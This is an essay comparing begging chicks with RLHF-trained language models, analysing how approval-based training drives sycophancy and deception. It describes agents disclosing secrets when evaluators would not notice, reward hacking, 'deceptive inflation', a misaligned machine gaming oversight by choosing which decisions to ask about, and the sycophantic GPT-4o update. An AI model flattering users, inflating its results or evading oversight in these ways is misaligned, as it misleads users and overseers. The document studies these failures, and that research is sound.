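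Other young animals also beg differently to different adults. *Do meerkat (Suricata suricatta) pups exhibit strategic begging behaviour* (2009) found that pups begged at higher rates when next to adults that provided more food. In *Nestling barn owls beg more intensely in the presence of their mother*, Roulin and Bersier found that owl chicks begged less to their fathers than to their mothers.

A pup or chick could do all of this without learning, by following an inherited rule such as "beg more to an adult in good condition". Bell argues that selection favours signallers that can identify different kinds of receiver and adjust to them. A young animal could do this by instinct, by learning or by both.

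### What a responsive parent gains

Even if learning distorts begging, parents can still benefit from responding to it. In a 2007 experiment, Grodzinski and Lotem fed hand-reared house sparrows as a responsive parent would, and found that such a parent did better than a hypothetical one that provided similar amounts of food regardless of begging.

The responsive parent had an advantage because it avoided wasting time by returning too soon to chicks that were already full, and it was less likely to overlook the same chick repeatedly. The advantage did not come from feeding chicks that would use the food more efficiently, since hungry chicks were no better at turning food into body mass. Responding also did not save the chicks costly begging.

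Chance alone makes such neglect surprisingly common. If a parent picks one of four chicks at random at each feeding, a particular chick has a (3/4)¹⁰, or about 6%, chance of getting nothing in ten feedings, and the chance that at least one of the four gets nothing is about 22%. Even a rough guide to hunger would help prevent this, provided a neglected chick begs harder. So begging can be useful to a parent even if learning makes it a less accurate sign of hunger.

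Regular meals do not seem to be part of the benefit. Grodzinski, Hauber and Lotem, in *The role of feeding regularity and nestling digestive efficiency in parent-offspring communication*, fed some sparrow chicks at regular intervals and others at extremely variable ones. The schedule had no effect on growth, digestion or begging. But their results suggest that chicks digest food less efficiently if they have to eat when almost full, so a parent may gain a little by waiting until a chick begs.

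The value of responding to begging probably varies with a species' circumstances. Martin and a co-author played amplified begging calls at the nests of 25 songbird species and measured how much more food the parents brought. Parents responded more in small species and in species with unpredictable food supplies or many nest predators. The finding about food appears to conflict with the 143-species comparison by Caro and colleagues, in which parents paid less attention to begging in unpredictable conditions. But that comparison looked at which chick gets the food, not how much food the parents bring. Parents could collect more food when the brood calls and still give most of it to the largest chick.

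The playback experiment also found little evidence that adult survival directly affects how strongly parents respond to begging. This counts somewhat against Shana Caro's suggestion that chicks exaggerate because parents likely to breed again respond less to the current brood.

### Learning outside the laboratory

It remains unclear how often learned begging causes parents in natural nests to misjudge hunger. Rodríguez-Gironés and colleagues suggest that the sparrow result may be an artefact of artificial rearing. For days, an experimenter can feed one chick only when it begs strongly and another even when it begs weakly. Real parents may treat their chicks in ways that lead the chicks to beg at levels that still reveal their hunger.

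Parents may also be able to correct for some learned differences. If small chicks generally have to beg one level harder to get food, a parent can subtract one level from a small chick's begging before comparing it with a large chick's. This works only if small chicks have similar experiences in different nests. If some learn to beg two levels harder and others don't change at all, a parent that subtracts one level will misjudge both.

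Field evidence partly supports the objection. In *Size matters but hunger prevails*, blue tit parents favoured the hungriest chick, which also begged most, so anything the chicks had learned did not hide a large difference in hunger. Fresneau and Müller likewise found that canary chicks begged more after going without food. They concluded that flexible behaviour is probably central to matching chicks' begging to their parents' feeding. Learning could therefore help a family coordinate, even if it also makes begging less reliable.

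But chicks raised by live parents also change their begging with experience. In *Parental influence on begging call structure in zebra finches (Taeniopygia guttata)*, Villain, Boucaud and colleagues (2015) moved 52 zebra finch chicks, two or three days old, to foster parents. Some foster parents were zebra finches and others were Bengalese finches, which have higher-pitched calls. Chicks raised by Bengalese finches developed higher-pitched begging calls with a narrower range of frequencies, and differences in growth did not explain the change. The effect was clear in males but not in females.

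The experiment used caged finches and measured the sound of their calls, not how hard they begged. The foster parents may have responded more to calls like those of their own species, in which case the chicks learned from being fed. The chicks may also have copied the calls they heard. The experiment therefore shows that begging can change without hand-rearing, but not that parents rewarded the change.

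Differences in recent experience are probably not the main reason that begging is such a rough guide to hunger. Before testing their laboratory starlings, Redondo and Parejo-Pulido fed every chick on demand in at least five practice trials and then at regular intervals the next morning. If starlings learn as quickly as sparrows, this should have removed much of the difference in what the chicks had learned. But the chicks' postures were a poor guide to how long they had waited.

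Rodríguez-Gironés and colleagues call for field experiments on how much parents can still learn from begging. One direct test would be to train chicks to beg at different levels, return them to a natural nest when they are equally hungry, and see whether the parents favour those that learned to beg harder.

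## The argument from nestlings to trained models, premise by premise

Training on human approval may make a language model's answers less honest for some of the same reasons that chicks exaggerate their hunger. The argument has four premises:

1. The evaluator's response decides which behaviour persists.
2. The evaluator cannot see the state it cares about.
3. What wins approval and what is good overlap only partly.
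4. A false signal costs the signaller little more than a true one.

If all four premises are true, signals should drift towards whatever raises the evaluator's response, whether or not they reflect what the evaluator wants to know.

Parts of this argument have precedents. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) applied biologists' definitions of reliable and deceptive animal signals to an AI signaller and a human receiver, but it also counted withholding a signal as deception. Biologists seldom do this because they don't usually expect the animals they study to cooperate, whereas people want an AI system to cooperate with them. *What can we learn from parent child alignment for AI* also compares AI with families, but puts the AI in the role of the caring parent. Extending the research on begging to RLHF is an inference, as is every link between birds and models below.

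### Approval and the model's "interest"

In Trivers's model, a chick's interests follow from its genes and those of its siblings. A language model has no genes or relatives, so "interest" has to mean something else for the model.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, trace the conflict to the reward. In principle a machine has the same goal as its designer, because the designer sets it. But if the reward differs from what people value, the machine can earn a high reward while serving them badly. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call such systems "weakly strategic" and reserve "strongly strategic" for systems that might rewrite their own rewards, alter their hardware or manipulate people. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) similarly treats a chatbot's "defection" as a disposition produced by training, more than an intention. So a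 behaviour is in a model's interest, in the sense used here, if training makes it more likely.

The nearest counterpart to relatedness is then the weight of a user's losses in the reward, though no source draws this parallel. Suppose raters notice one harmful error in four, and lower the score by the full amount of the harm when they do. On average, the user's loss counts at a quarter of its value, as a half-sibling's loss does for a chick. Developers can raise this weight by checking more answers, whereas a chick can't change its relatedness to its siblings.

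*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* gives a general version of the first premise. It describes a model as a collection of "cognitive patterns", or computations that influence what the model does, in which reinforcement learning strengthens the patterns that lead to high reward. In its main example, a coding system earns reward for passing tests and for a high reward-model score. A system that only tried to write correct code would earn less than one that also satisfied faulty tests and produced what the reward model scores highly.

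The best objection is that approval isn't the only influence on a model. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that language models learn to simulate many characters from their original training text, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. If that character is honest, a model might stay honest even where a false answer would have earned more approval. The behavioural selection model allows for this too. Many current models probably finish training without learning certain ways of gaming the reward, because they never tried them. Developers also test models before release and can change the training if they dislike the results.

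The first premise therefore holds in a weaker form. Approval changes how often a model does things it already sometimes does, and this effect grows with optimisation pressure. We can therefore predict which way a model's answers will drift, but not how far.

### Hidden hunger and hidden errors

A parent can't see how hungry a chick is, but a rater can see the whole answer and could in principle check every claim in it. Raters usually miss errors because they lack time or expertise. The second premise is therefore weak for short factual questions and strong for work that the rater couldn't have done. In AXRP's *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* (2024), Emmons, an AI researcher, discusses problems that can arise when models are smarter than the people giving feedback, such as "deceptive inflation", in which an AI makes its results look better than they are.

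Even expert evaluators may have to rely on how a system behaves during testing. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, call such evaluation "phenotypic" and warn that it limits how well people can test for rare, catastrophic failures.

Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught*, work out what happens when evaluators overlook some bad behaviour. They imagine an AI agent that negotiates a deal by email and must not disclose confidential messages. One version of the agent never discloses them, while another does so whenever it would help and nobody would notice.

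| Situation | Agent that never discloses | Agent that discloses when unnoticed | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators would notice | Discloses nothing | Discloses nothing | Both earn the same |
| Evaluators score the deal but miss the disclosure | Fails to close the deal | Closes the deal | The second earns more |
| Nobody scores the episode | Discloses nothing | Discloses when it pays | None |

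Training can't favour the first agent in any of these situations, and in one it favours the second. Baum and colleagues claim only that training selects for the second kind of agent, not that every trained model becomes one. They note that training on written demonstrations works differently, because it doesn't penalise violations.

Another objection is that nestlings mostly signal need, whereas an answer signals its own quality. This difference makes honesty harder to maintain in models. Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2025), in *Undermining Mental Proof*, distinguish two ways in which a signal can separate two types of signaller. Either both types gain equally but one loses less by sending the signal, or both lose the same amount but one gains more. Begging can work in the second way, as it does in the one-meal game.

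A high score, by contrast, rewards a wrong answer as much as a right one. If hungry and sated chicks had gained equally from the food in that game, no cost that was the same for both could have deterred only the sated ones. So RLHF seems to lack the difference in benefits that can keep begging honest, and only a difference in costs could replace it. This is an inference from Wojtowicz and DeDeo's distinction, which they apply to people who use AI, not to how developers train it.

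### Good answers and answers that please

Direct evidence supports the third premise. Chatbots affirm users' views 49% more often than people do, according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*. Schneier on Security's *AI Chatbots and Trust* (2026) describes research in which participants found sycophantic answers more trustworthy than balanced ones and couldn't tell the two apart.

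But approval and quality still overlap, and training on approval can improve both. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, models programs that design their own successors. A program's fitness is the amount of computing power that people allocate to its successors. If fitness has an upper limit, and every program has at least some minimum chance of producing a copy that will go on copying itself unchanged, average fitness approaches the highest fitness of any reachable program. If deceiving human judges adds to the fitness a program gains from genuine capability, selection favours both.

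A similar calculation applies to RLHF, although RLHF doesn't involve programs that design successors. Suppose an answer's score is q + m, where q is what it earns by being correct and m is what it earns by sounding good. If training independently raises q and m by one point each, the score rises by two points, but only one of them comes from correctness. Raters would be right to think the model had improved, but would overestimate by how much.

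Correctness can also fall if the two compete for the same space. Suppose an answer has room for one more sentence. A reassuring one would add 1.2 points and a necessary warning would add 1, so training favours reassurance. Both calculations are inferences, but the second has a close parallel in economics. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe how paying teachers according to test scores can lead them to neglect things that tests don't measure, such as creative problem-solving. A fixed salary may work better, even though test scores are easy to measure. They suggest that designers may likewise need to weaken a machine's reward for a measurable task to protect the parts they can't measure.

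As another remedy, Harris proposes basing the reward on an objective task instead of human judgement. This would remove the benefit of deceiving a judge, but the objective measure might still differ from what people want. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield mention a system that OpenAI rewarded for points in a boat-racing game. The system collected points by going in circles and never finished the race. So an objective measure weakens the third premise only if it captures what people value.

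### What a false answer costs

A language model needs about as much computation to write a false sentence as a true one. Economists use the term "cheap talk" for communication that affects what people gain or lose but takes no resources to send and is hard to verify directly. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) uses the theory of cheap talk to test whether language models stay honest when being vague would benefit them.

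The penalty for drifting from the base policy is a cost of a kind, but it depends on how unusual an answer is, not on whether it is false. If a model can give only two answers, one true (T) and one false (F), the policy that maximises the RLHF objective satisfies

π(F) / π(T) = [π₀(F) / π₀(T)] × e^((r_F − r_T) / β).

Suppose the base policy gives the false answer 40% of the time, and the reward model scores it one point higher than the true one. With β = 2, the trained model gives the false answer about 52% of the time. With β = 0.5, which means stronger optimisation pressure, it does so about 83% of the time. If the reward model scored the false answer one point lower than the true one, the trained model would give it about 8% of the time at β = 0.5. Training makes the higher-scoring answer more common, whether or not it is true, and the penalty limits the size of the change.

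A stronger objection is that lying can bring penalties. *How online misinformation works* (2025) gives the example of animals, from ground squirrels to vervet monkeys, that ignore or ostracise individuals whose signals are often unreliable. Raters can similarly penalise the errors they catch. Suppose they catch one false answer in ten, and each of the other nine gains one point. The penalty for the one they catch must then exceed nine points for false answers to lose points on average.

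Even a very small cost of lying may sometimes be enough. In the model in *Truth and Deception* (2026), communication becomes fully revealing as that cost shrinks towards zero, but not if it is exactly zero. But in the one-meal game, a cost of 0.05 was too low to stop sated chicks from begging, probably because a chick could only beg or stay quiet. With many possible messages, receivers can learn how much each type of sender exaggerates and correct for it. A fixed reward model can't make such corrections during training, so the paper's result may not apply to RLHF. Neither of these explanations comes from the paper.

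The fourth premise is therefore true of writing an answer, but may not be true of training. Whether training penalizes a false answer depends on how often evaluators catch it and what they do when they catch it.

### Asking for help as a costly signal

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider whether people could create a burden that fell mainly on a badly aligned machine. They start from the economist Michael Spence's 1973 model of job applicants. In the model, an employer can't see how able applicants are, but offers a higher wage to those with a certain level of education. If education is sufficiently harder for less able applicants, only the able ones will find it worth getting, even if it teaches them nothing useful.

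The equivalent for a machine might be its willingness to ask for human input. If a person replaces the machine's preferred action with another, the machine loses little if its goals closely match the person's, and more if they don't. Suppose people will trust a machine only if it asks about an important decision, and the machine gains 3 from their trust. If a well-aligned machine loses 1 from intervention and a badly aligned one loses 5, only the well-aligned one will ask.

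The badly aligned machine could cheat by choosing what to ask about. It might ask about ten minor decisions, losing 0.2 on each, but not about the one where asking would make it lose 5. If people counted only the number of questions, it would gain their trust and lose only 2 in total. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield see this problem and suggest that people would have to consider which actions the machine asks about, not just how often it asks.

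Their proposal fits the trade-off account of honesty better than the handicap principle. A perfectly aligned machine would lose nothing when a person intervened, so it could signal honestly without a penalty. But the signal works only if the machine weighs the loss of control when deciding whether to ask for help. If raters reward requests for help, training will make such requests common in all models, whatever their goals, which biologists would call pooling. Both points are inferences, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield present the idea itself as speculative and intend it for future systems that might resist changes to their rewards.

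### Ranked answers and rival siblings

When a rater compares two answers, each answer's chance of winning depends only on the difference between their scores. If two answers are equally good and flattery adds a point to one, the flattering answer wins about 73% of comparisons instead of half. If both flatter equally, each wins half the time again, so neither gains anything. Chicks scrambling for food face a similar problem, because when all of them stretch higher, none gains an advantage.

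The analogy fails in an important way because the same model usually writes both answers. Comparing them changes one set of parameters and doesn't deprive a rival, as feeding one nestling can deprive its sibling. In Trivers's terms, the two answers are as closely related as possible (r = 1), so neither would benefit from exaggerating at the other's expense. Exaggeration may instead harm the user, who isn't one of the competitors.

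Approval also isn't limited like a fixed supply of food, because a trained reward model can give every answer a high score. Some training algorithms compare each answer's score with the average for the same prompt, but those answers all come from the same model.

Models from rival companies resemble rival chicks more closely, because a user who chooses one may stop using another. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), competitive pressure in a simulated bidding contest led self-improving agents to develop and keep deceptive strategies. Such agents have no stake in each other's success, so they resemble a cowbird and its nestmates more than a brood of siblings.

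### Evolution, breeding and learning

Some philosophers object more generally that evolution is a poor guide to machine learning. Boudry and Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine?* that AI development is only marginally Darwinian. Natural selection typically works on small, unplanned variations that pass from parents to offspring, whereas AI developers plan their changes, sometimes redesign whole systems and borrow ideas from competitors. They compare AI development to domestication, in which people can select for docility, and doubt that it will produce selfish machines.

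*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* takes a similar view and offers dogs as an encouraging example. Breeders selected dogs for good behaviour towards people, and most breeds rarely attack anyone unprovoked. Gradient training should be more efficient than breeding because it adjusts each parameter directly instead of relying on useful mutations.

Others find the comparison with breeding less reassuring. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* points out that breeders have selected animals for traits that don't affect people's ability to control them. Developers, however, select AI systems for cognitive capacity, which might affect people's ability to control those systems.

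Boudry and Friederich's objection counts against predictions that AI will become selfish or domineering, but the argument from begging doesn't depend on those predictions. It requires only that an evaluator's mistakes influence what the signaller does next. A breeder who chose puppies for looking healthy would get healthier-looking dogs, and foresight would help only if the breeder knew when looks were a poor guide to health.

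Learned begging is also a closer parallel to RLHF than evolved begging. According to the article on selective breeding, learning resembles gradient training because both make fine, targeted adjustments. But people have little control over what their own brains find rewarding, whereas breeders and developers choose what to reward. The sparrows that Kedar and colleagues fed by hand learned as individuals, and someone else set the reward, so they resemble RLHF in both respects. Unlike a chick, a model can pass its learned habits to its successors. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) calls this Lamarckian evolution, after the idea that offspring inherit traits their parents acquired.

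Sparrows and models still differ in two ways. A chick begs less once it is full, whereas training keeps pushing a model towards higher scores until the drift penalty or the developers stop it, so exaggeration is more likely in models. It is also easier to correct in models, because developers can change the evaluator between training runs by hiring experts, retraining the reward model or adding automatic checks. The last three premises therefore describe particular training arrangements, and developers may be able to make some of them false.

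### Five predictions

If the premises hold, the comparison leads to five predictions about approval-trained models. All five are inferences.

| Prediction | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| Approval rises faster than correctness | Careful checks show that correctness rises at least as much as the share of answers that raters accept |
| Competition lowers honesty | Models trained with and without rivals, for otherwise equal rewards, are equally honest |
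| Behaviour reflects past reward more than the true state | Copies of a model trained under different approval rules still answer alike, and their answers vary mainly with what is correct |
| Signals are fitted to receivers who respond | A model that can tell receivers apart, and earned more by misleading some of them, misleads all of them equally |
| Removing the reward does not promptly restore honesty | False signals disappear in less training than they took to develop |

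The first prediction is the most likely to be correct but the least distinctive. Anyone who knew about over-optimisation would make it without having heard of begging, so confirming it would provide little evidence about whether birds are a useful guide.

The second premise is the least secure, because ranking a model's own answers is so unlike competition between siblings. Separate models competing for the same users would be a fairer test.

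The third prediction is that past rewards affect a model's behaviour more than the truth does, in the way that equally hungry sparrows begged differently after different training. This is demanding because showing that rewards have some effect would not be enough, since producing that effect is the purpose of training. To test the prediction, researchers would have to vary both the approval rule and the correct answer, then compare how much each changes what the model writes.

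The fourth prediction applies only if a model has some clue to who is judging it. Mongoose pups could distinguish their usual escorts from other adults, but a model that sees only the prompt may have no such information. If it then treats everyone alike, that wouldn't refute the prediction.

The fifth needs the most careful test. If training stops, the model's parameters stay the same, so nothing would change its behaviour. An informative experiment would continue training after removing the scoring advantage of false answers. In the example with two answers, equal scores would eventually bring the share of false answers down from 83% to the base policy's 40%, because the drift penalty would still apply. The prediction is about how long this takes. Even if raters began to reward honest answers, recovery could be slow if the model by then tried them as rarely as hungry sparrows tried weak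 begging.

Researchers would also have to check answers whose errors the raters would miss, since a model might become honest only where raters would notice errors. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* similarly warns that models behaving identically in training can behave very differently after release, depending on what motivated them.

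## Sycophancy: when raters reward agreement

Training a model on the approval of raters who like to be agreed with can make it more sycophantic. The raters' own bias stays fixed, like a reed warbler's habit of bringing more food when it hears faster calling. How much the model changes depends partly on the raters and partly on how it behaved before training.

### From biased scores to a sycophantic model

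Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. They consider prompts in which the user states a false belief or implies it through the wording of a question, and count an answer as sycophantic if it endorses that belief. They exclude errors a model would make without any hint from the user.

For any set of possible answers, the policy that maximises the RLHF objective is

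π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) e^(βr(x, y)) / Z,

where π₀ is the base policy, r is the score and Z is a number that makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to one. Training therefore multiplies the probability of each answer by a weight that grows exponentially with its score. Here β stands for optimisation pressure. It is the reciprocal of the β that set the strength of the drift penalty in earlier formulas, so a larger β now means that the model moves further.

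Let A be 1 if an answer endorses the false belief and 0 if it doesn't. Training changes the share of sycophantic answers by

Cov(A, e^(βr)) / Z,

where the covariance is taken over the answers that the base policy gives. Sycophancy rises exactly when agreeing answers tend to carry larger weights than the others. The expression matches the covariance term in the Price equation, with e^(βr)/Z as an answer's relative fitness.

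For a yes-or-no trait like this one, the change simplifies to

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z.

Here p is the share of the base policy's answers that agree with the false belief, m₁ is the average weight of those answers, and m₀ is the average weight of the rest.

Suppose that every agreeing answer scores 1, every correction scores 0, and β is 1. Then m₁ is about 2.72 and m₀ is 1. If the base policy agrees 10% of the time, Z is 0.1 × 2.72 + 0.9 = 1.17, and training raises the agreement rate by 0.09 × 1.72 / 1.17 = 0.13, from 10% to 23%. With other base policies, the same scores can change the rate by very different amounts.

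| Agreement before training | p(1 − p) | Agreement after training | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 2.7% | +1.7 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 23.2% | +13.2 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 73.1% | +23.1 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 96.1% | +6.1 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 99.6% | +0.6 |

Training has little to reinforce in a model that hardly ever agrees with a false claim. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a base policy is almost immune if it is confident in what it knows, whatever the user thinks. But that holds only under moderate pressure. With β at 5 instead of 1, the model in the first row would go from agreeing 1% of the time to agreeing 60% of the time.

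### Average scores and extreme ones

Under weak pressure, whether sycophancy rises or falls depends only on average scores. It rises if agreeing answers average higher than corrections. Under strong pressure, a few extreme scores can matter more than the average.

Suppose that every agreeing answer scores 1, nine corrections in ten score 0, and the tenth scores 5. The average correction scores only 0.5, so weak pressure favours agreement: at β = 0.2, the average weights are 1.22 for agreeing answers and 1.17 for corrections. At β = 1, they are 2.72 and 15.7, so training makes the model correct the user more often. The opposite can happen if a reward model greatly overrates a few flattering answers. A developer who compared only average scores would miss either reversal.

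Developers can also use a reward model without further training, by having the base policy write N answers and keeping the one with the highest score. Shapira and colleagues show that this "best-of-N" selection changes the share of sycophantic answers by

N Cov(A, U^(N−1)),

where U is the fraction of the base policy's answers that score no higher than the one in question. If agreeing answers always outscored corrections and made up 20% of the total, the winner would be sycophantic 59% of the time with four answers to choose from and 97% of the time with 16.

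### Where the bias comes from

Optimisation amplifies a bias that is already in the scores. With enough data and a reward model flexible enough to match the raters' choices, the average score gap between agreeing answers and corrections equals the average log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correction affect this gap.

Raters can choose the agreeing answer in most of those comparisons and still produce a reward that favours corrections. Suppose that nine in ten agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, and that the rest are so bad that they win only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers win 54% of comparisons overall, but their average score is about 0.09 below that of corrections, because the reward model gives the bad ones a very low score to match their 1% win rate.

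Raters might favour agreement because it seems kinder, even when they don't share the user's belief. Or they might share the belief and think a correction is wrong. If the second reason is important, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but don't test it.

Collecting more ratings wouldn't remove a bias that most raters share. Ghasemi and Crowley prove in *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that if biased feedback ranks the wrong action first, a learner that successfully follows the feedback keeps choosing that action and loses about the same amount of true value each time. Methods that judge raters by their agreement with the majority fail in the same way, because they treat the honest minority as unreliable.

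### A penalty for agreeing

Developers could cancel the amplification by subtracting a penalty λ from the score of any answer that endorses a false belief. The penalty that just prevents an increase is

λ = (1/β) log(m₁/m₀),

or zero if m₁ is no larger than m₀. In the example with β = 1, λ is log 2.72 = 1, exactly the point that agreeing answers gained for agreeing, and agreement returns to 10%. Of all the policies that are no more sycophantic than the base policy, this one is the closest to what ordinary RLHF would have produced. It therefore keeps as much as possible of what the model learned from the ratings.

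The penalty only brings sycophancy back to the base policy's level, so a model that endorsed a false claim 40% of the time before training would still do so afterwards. Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would also take too much computation. Shapira and colleagues suggest using a single penalty for all prompts that contain false beliefs, which controls average sycophancy but lets it rise on some prompts if it falls on others.

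Both versions need a way to detect agreement and to know when the user is wrong. A model under strong optimisation pressure may learn to endorse a belief in ways the detector misses, such as framing the evidence selectively. Shapira and colleagues didn't test the penalty, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal from the reward made the answers chosen by best-of-N less sycophantic.

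### Testing the scores

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement. In some of their prompts, a user asked a general-knowledge question and added a wrong guess, such as that muscle can turn into fat. In others, the user responded to the model's answer to such a question by asking whether it was sure. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. The researchers then scored the answers with publicly available reward models trained on human comparisons.

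On about 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. The share was similar for three reward models with about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters. On the remaining prompts, the corrective answers scored higher, so training a model to maximise these scores should make it less sycophantic there.

That happened under best-of-N selection. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the scores favoured agreement and fell on the others. The result is partly built in, since the same reward model sorted the prompts and chose the winning answers. But a different model wrote the answers in the second test, so it does show that the bias carries over from one model's answers to another's. The only model compared before and after reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic afterwards.

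The 30–40% figure is less secure. The instructions that produced agreement probably also produced a warmer and more confident style, which reward models may score higher regardless of agreement. Some prompts also contain no false belief to correct, such as one in which the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

### How much raters prefer agreement

Agreeing with someone who is right isn't sycophantic, so a study that counts all agreement as sycophancy will overstate the problem. To avoid this, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues assessed the user's claim as well as the model's answer in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a study done at Meta. Their automated grader places each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. It also classifies the claim as valid, invalid, contested or another kind, and flags agreement that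 the claim didn't warrant. The grader matched the majority label on 92% of 299 examples that three of the researchers had labelled.

They applied it to three sets of human preference data. Chatbot Arena collects votes from people using an open website. For HH-RLHF, crowd workers at Anthropic chose the more helpful answer as if they had made the request themselves. Community Alignment uses raters in five countries to try to capture diverse values.

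| Dataset | Preferred answer was more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Raters slightly favoured agreement, often where it was appropriate. For valid factual claims, they preferred the more agreeable answer by 14.5 points in HH-RLHF, 14.2 in Chatbot Arena and 4.1 in Community Alignment. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, that preference fell to 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, and raters in Community Alignment preferred the less agreeable answer by 2.3 points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the simple story that models learn to flatter because raters generally prefer agreement.

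Chatbot Arena fits that conclusion less well. Its difference for invalid moral claims was 23.4 points, larger than its difference for valid factual claims. Chatbot Arena voters rate answers to their own messages, so the conjecture about such raters would predict this result. But the comparison can't show whether the conjecture is right, because the three datasets differ in many other ways, including the topics people raised and the instructions they received.

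A weak preference can also have a large effect once a developer optimises for it. Leaving out ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of comparisons in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. A reward model could reproduce that rate with a score gap of 0.36. If the same gap applied to a false claim that the base policy endorsed half the time, training would raise agreement to 59% at β = 1 and to 86% at β = 5. With Community Alignment's gap of about 0.10, agreement would reach only 62% at β = 5.

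These figures are illustrative, because the averages mix valid and invalid claims and Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on the ratings. But the figures show how both papers can be right. The Meta study measured how strongly raters prefer agreement, and the amplification theorem describes what training does with whatever preference exists.

A model could also learn to agree too readily from reasonable ratings. If users in the data are usually right, the answer that agrees with them is usually better, and a reward model that can't detect when a user is wrong may learn to reward agreement in general. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise this possibility too.

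### Automated judges with agreeable instructions

Some developers replace human raters with a language model that grades answers against a written rubric. This removes the rater's wish to be agreed with, but the rubric can still reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Anthropic's model Claude Opus to write rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong."

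The team chose 20 values that seemed likely to have this effect. For each value, they trained two copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, one with a rubric that emphasised the value and one with a rubric that favoured its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the copies trained to emphasise the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% for the other copies and 37.9% for a model trained with a neutral judge. For all 20 values, the copy trained to emphasise the value was more sycophantic than the copy trained to favour its opposite.

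The gap grew throughout training, from 0.3 points after 10 steps to 1.1 after 250, 1.7 after 500 and 3.0 after 1,000. This fits the theorem, which describes a fixed bias whose effect increases with optimisation pressure, and the gap might have widened further with more training. But the team had looked for values that would cause trouble. When they drew 20 values at random, emphasising them made the model more sycophantic in some cases and less so in others.

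### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people were then using each week. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By 27 April, OpenAI had concluded something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

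OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published within days, attributed the problem to too much weight on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave more detail on 2 May. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

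Giving a useful signal more weight could make training encourage flattery. Suppose, with invented figures, the main signal scores a flattering answer half a point below a frank one, while the thumbs signal scores it 1.5 points above. If the thumbs signal makes up 10% of the total reward, flattery loses 0.3 points overall and training discourages it. If that share rises to 30% and the scores stay the same, flattery gains 0.1 points and training encourages it. The two effects cancel out at 25%.

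The thumbs data also came from people rating answers to their own messages. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia expect the bias towards agreement to be strongest in this setup.

OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem before the release. The model did well on automated tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. A small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it, but some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company released the model based on the users' response and later called this the wrong decision.

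The user trial was a poor safeguard because it relied on much the same judgement as the thumbs signal. If users reward flattery during training, they are likely to reward it again in a trial, so a good result can't show whether the model has become more useful or merely more pleasing. The expert testers applied a different standard, OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave, and their warning turned out to be right. The earlier comparison with begging also predicts this pattern, in which approval rises faster than quality.

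The episode suggests but does not establish that training on user feedback contributed to the sycophancy. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment, and neither account reports an experiment that retrained the model without the thumbs data. Such an experiment could have separated the effect of user feedback from that of the other changes.

### Models that know who is asking

OpenAI also noticed that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse, but it had no evidence of a general effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues have since found one in a controlled test. They wrote 3,298 messages designed to elicit unwarranted agreement, each in the voice of a fictional person, and sent them to 14 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. Placing a one-paragraph profile of that person directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points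 on average.

All 14 models became more sycophantic, by amounts ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the effect depended on the profile matching the user. A long conversation about mathematics, science and coding lowered inappropriate agreement by 1.5 points. When such a conversation came between the profile and the message, inappropriate agreement was only 2.4 points higher than with neither the profile nor the conversation.

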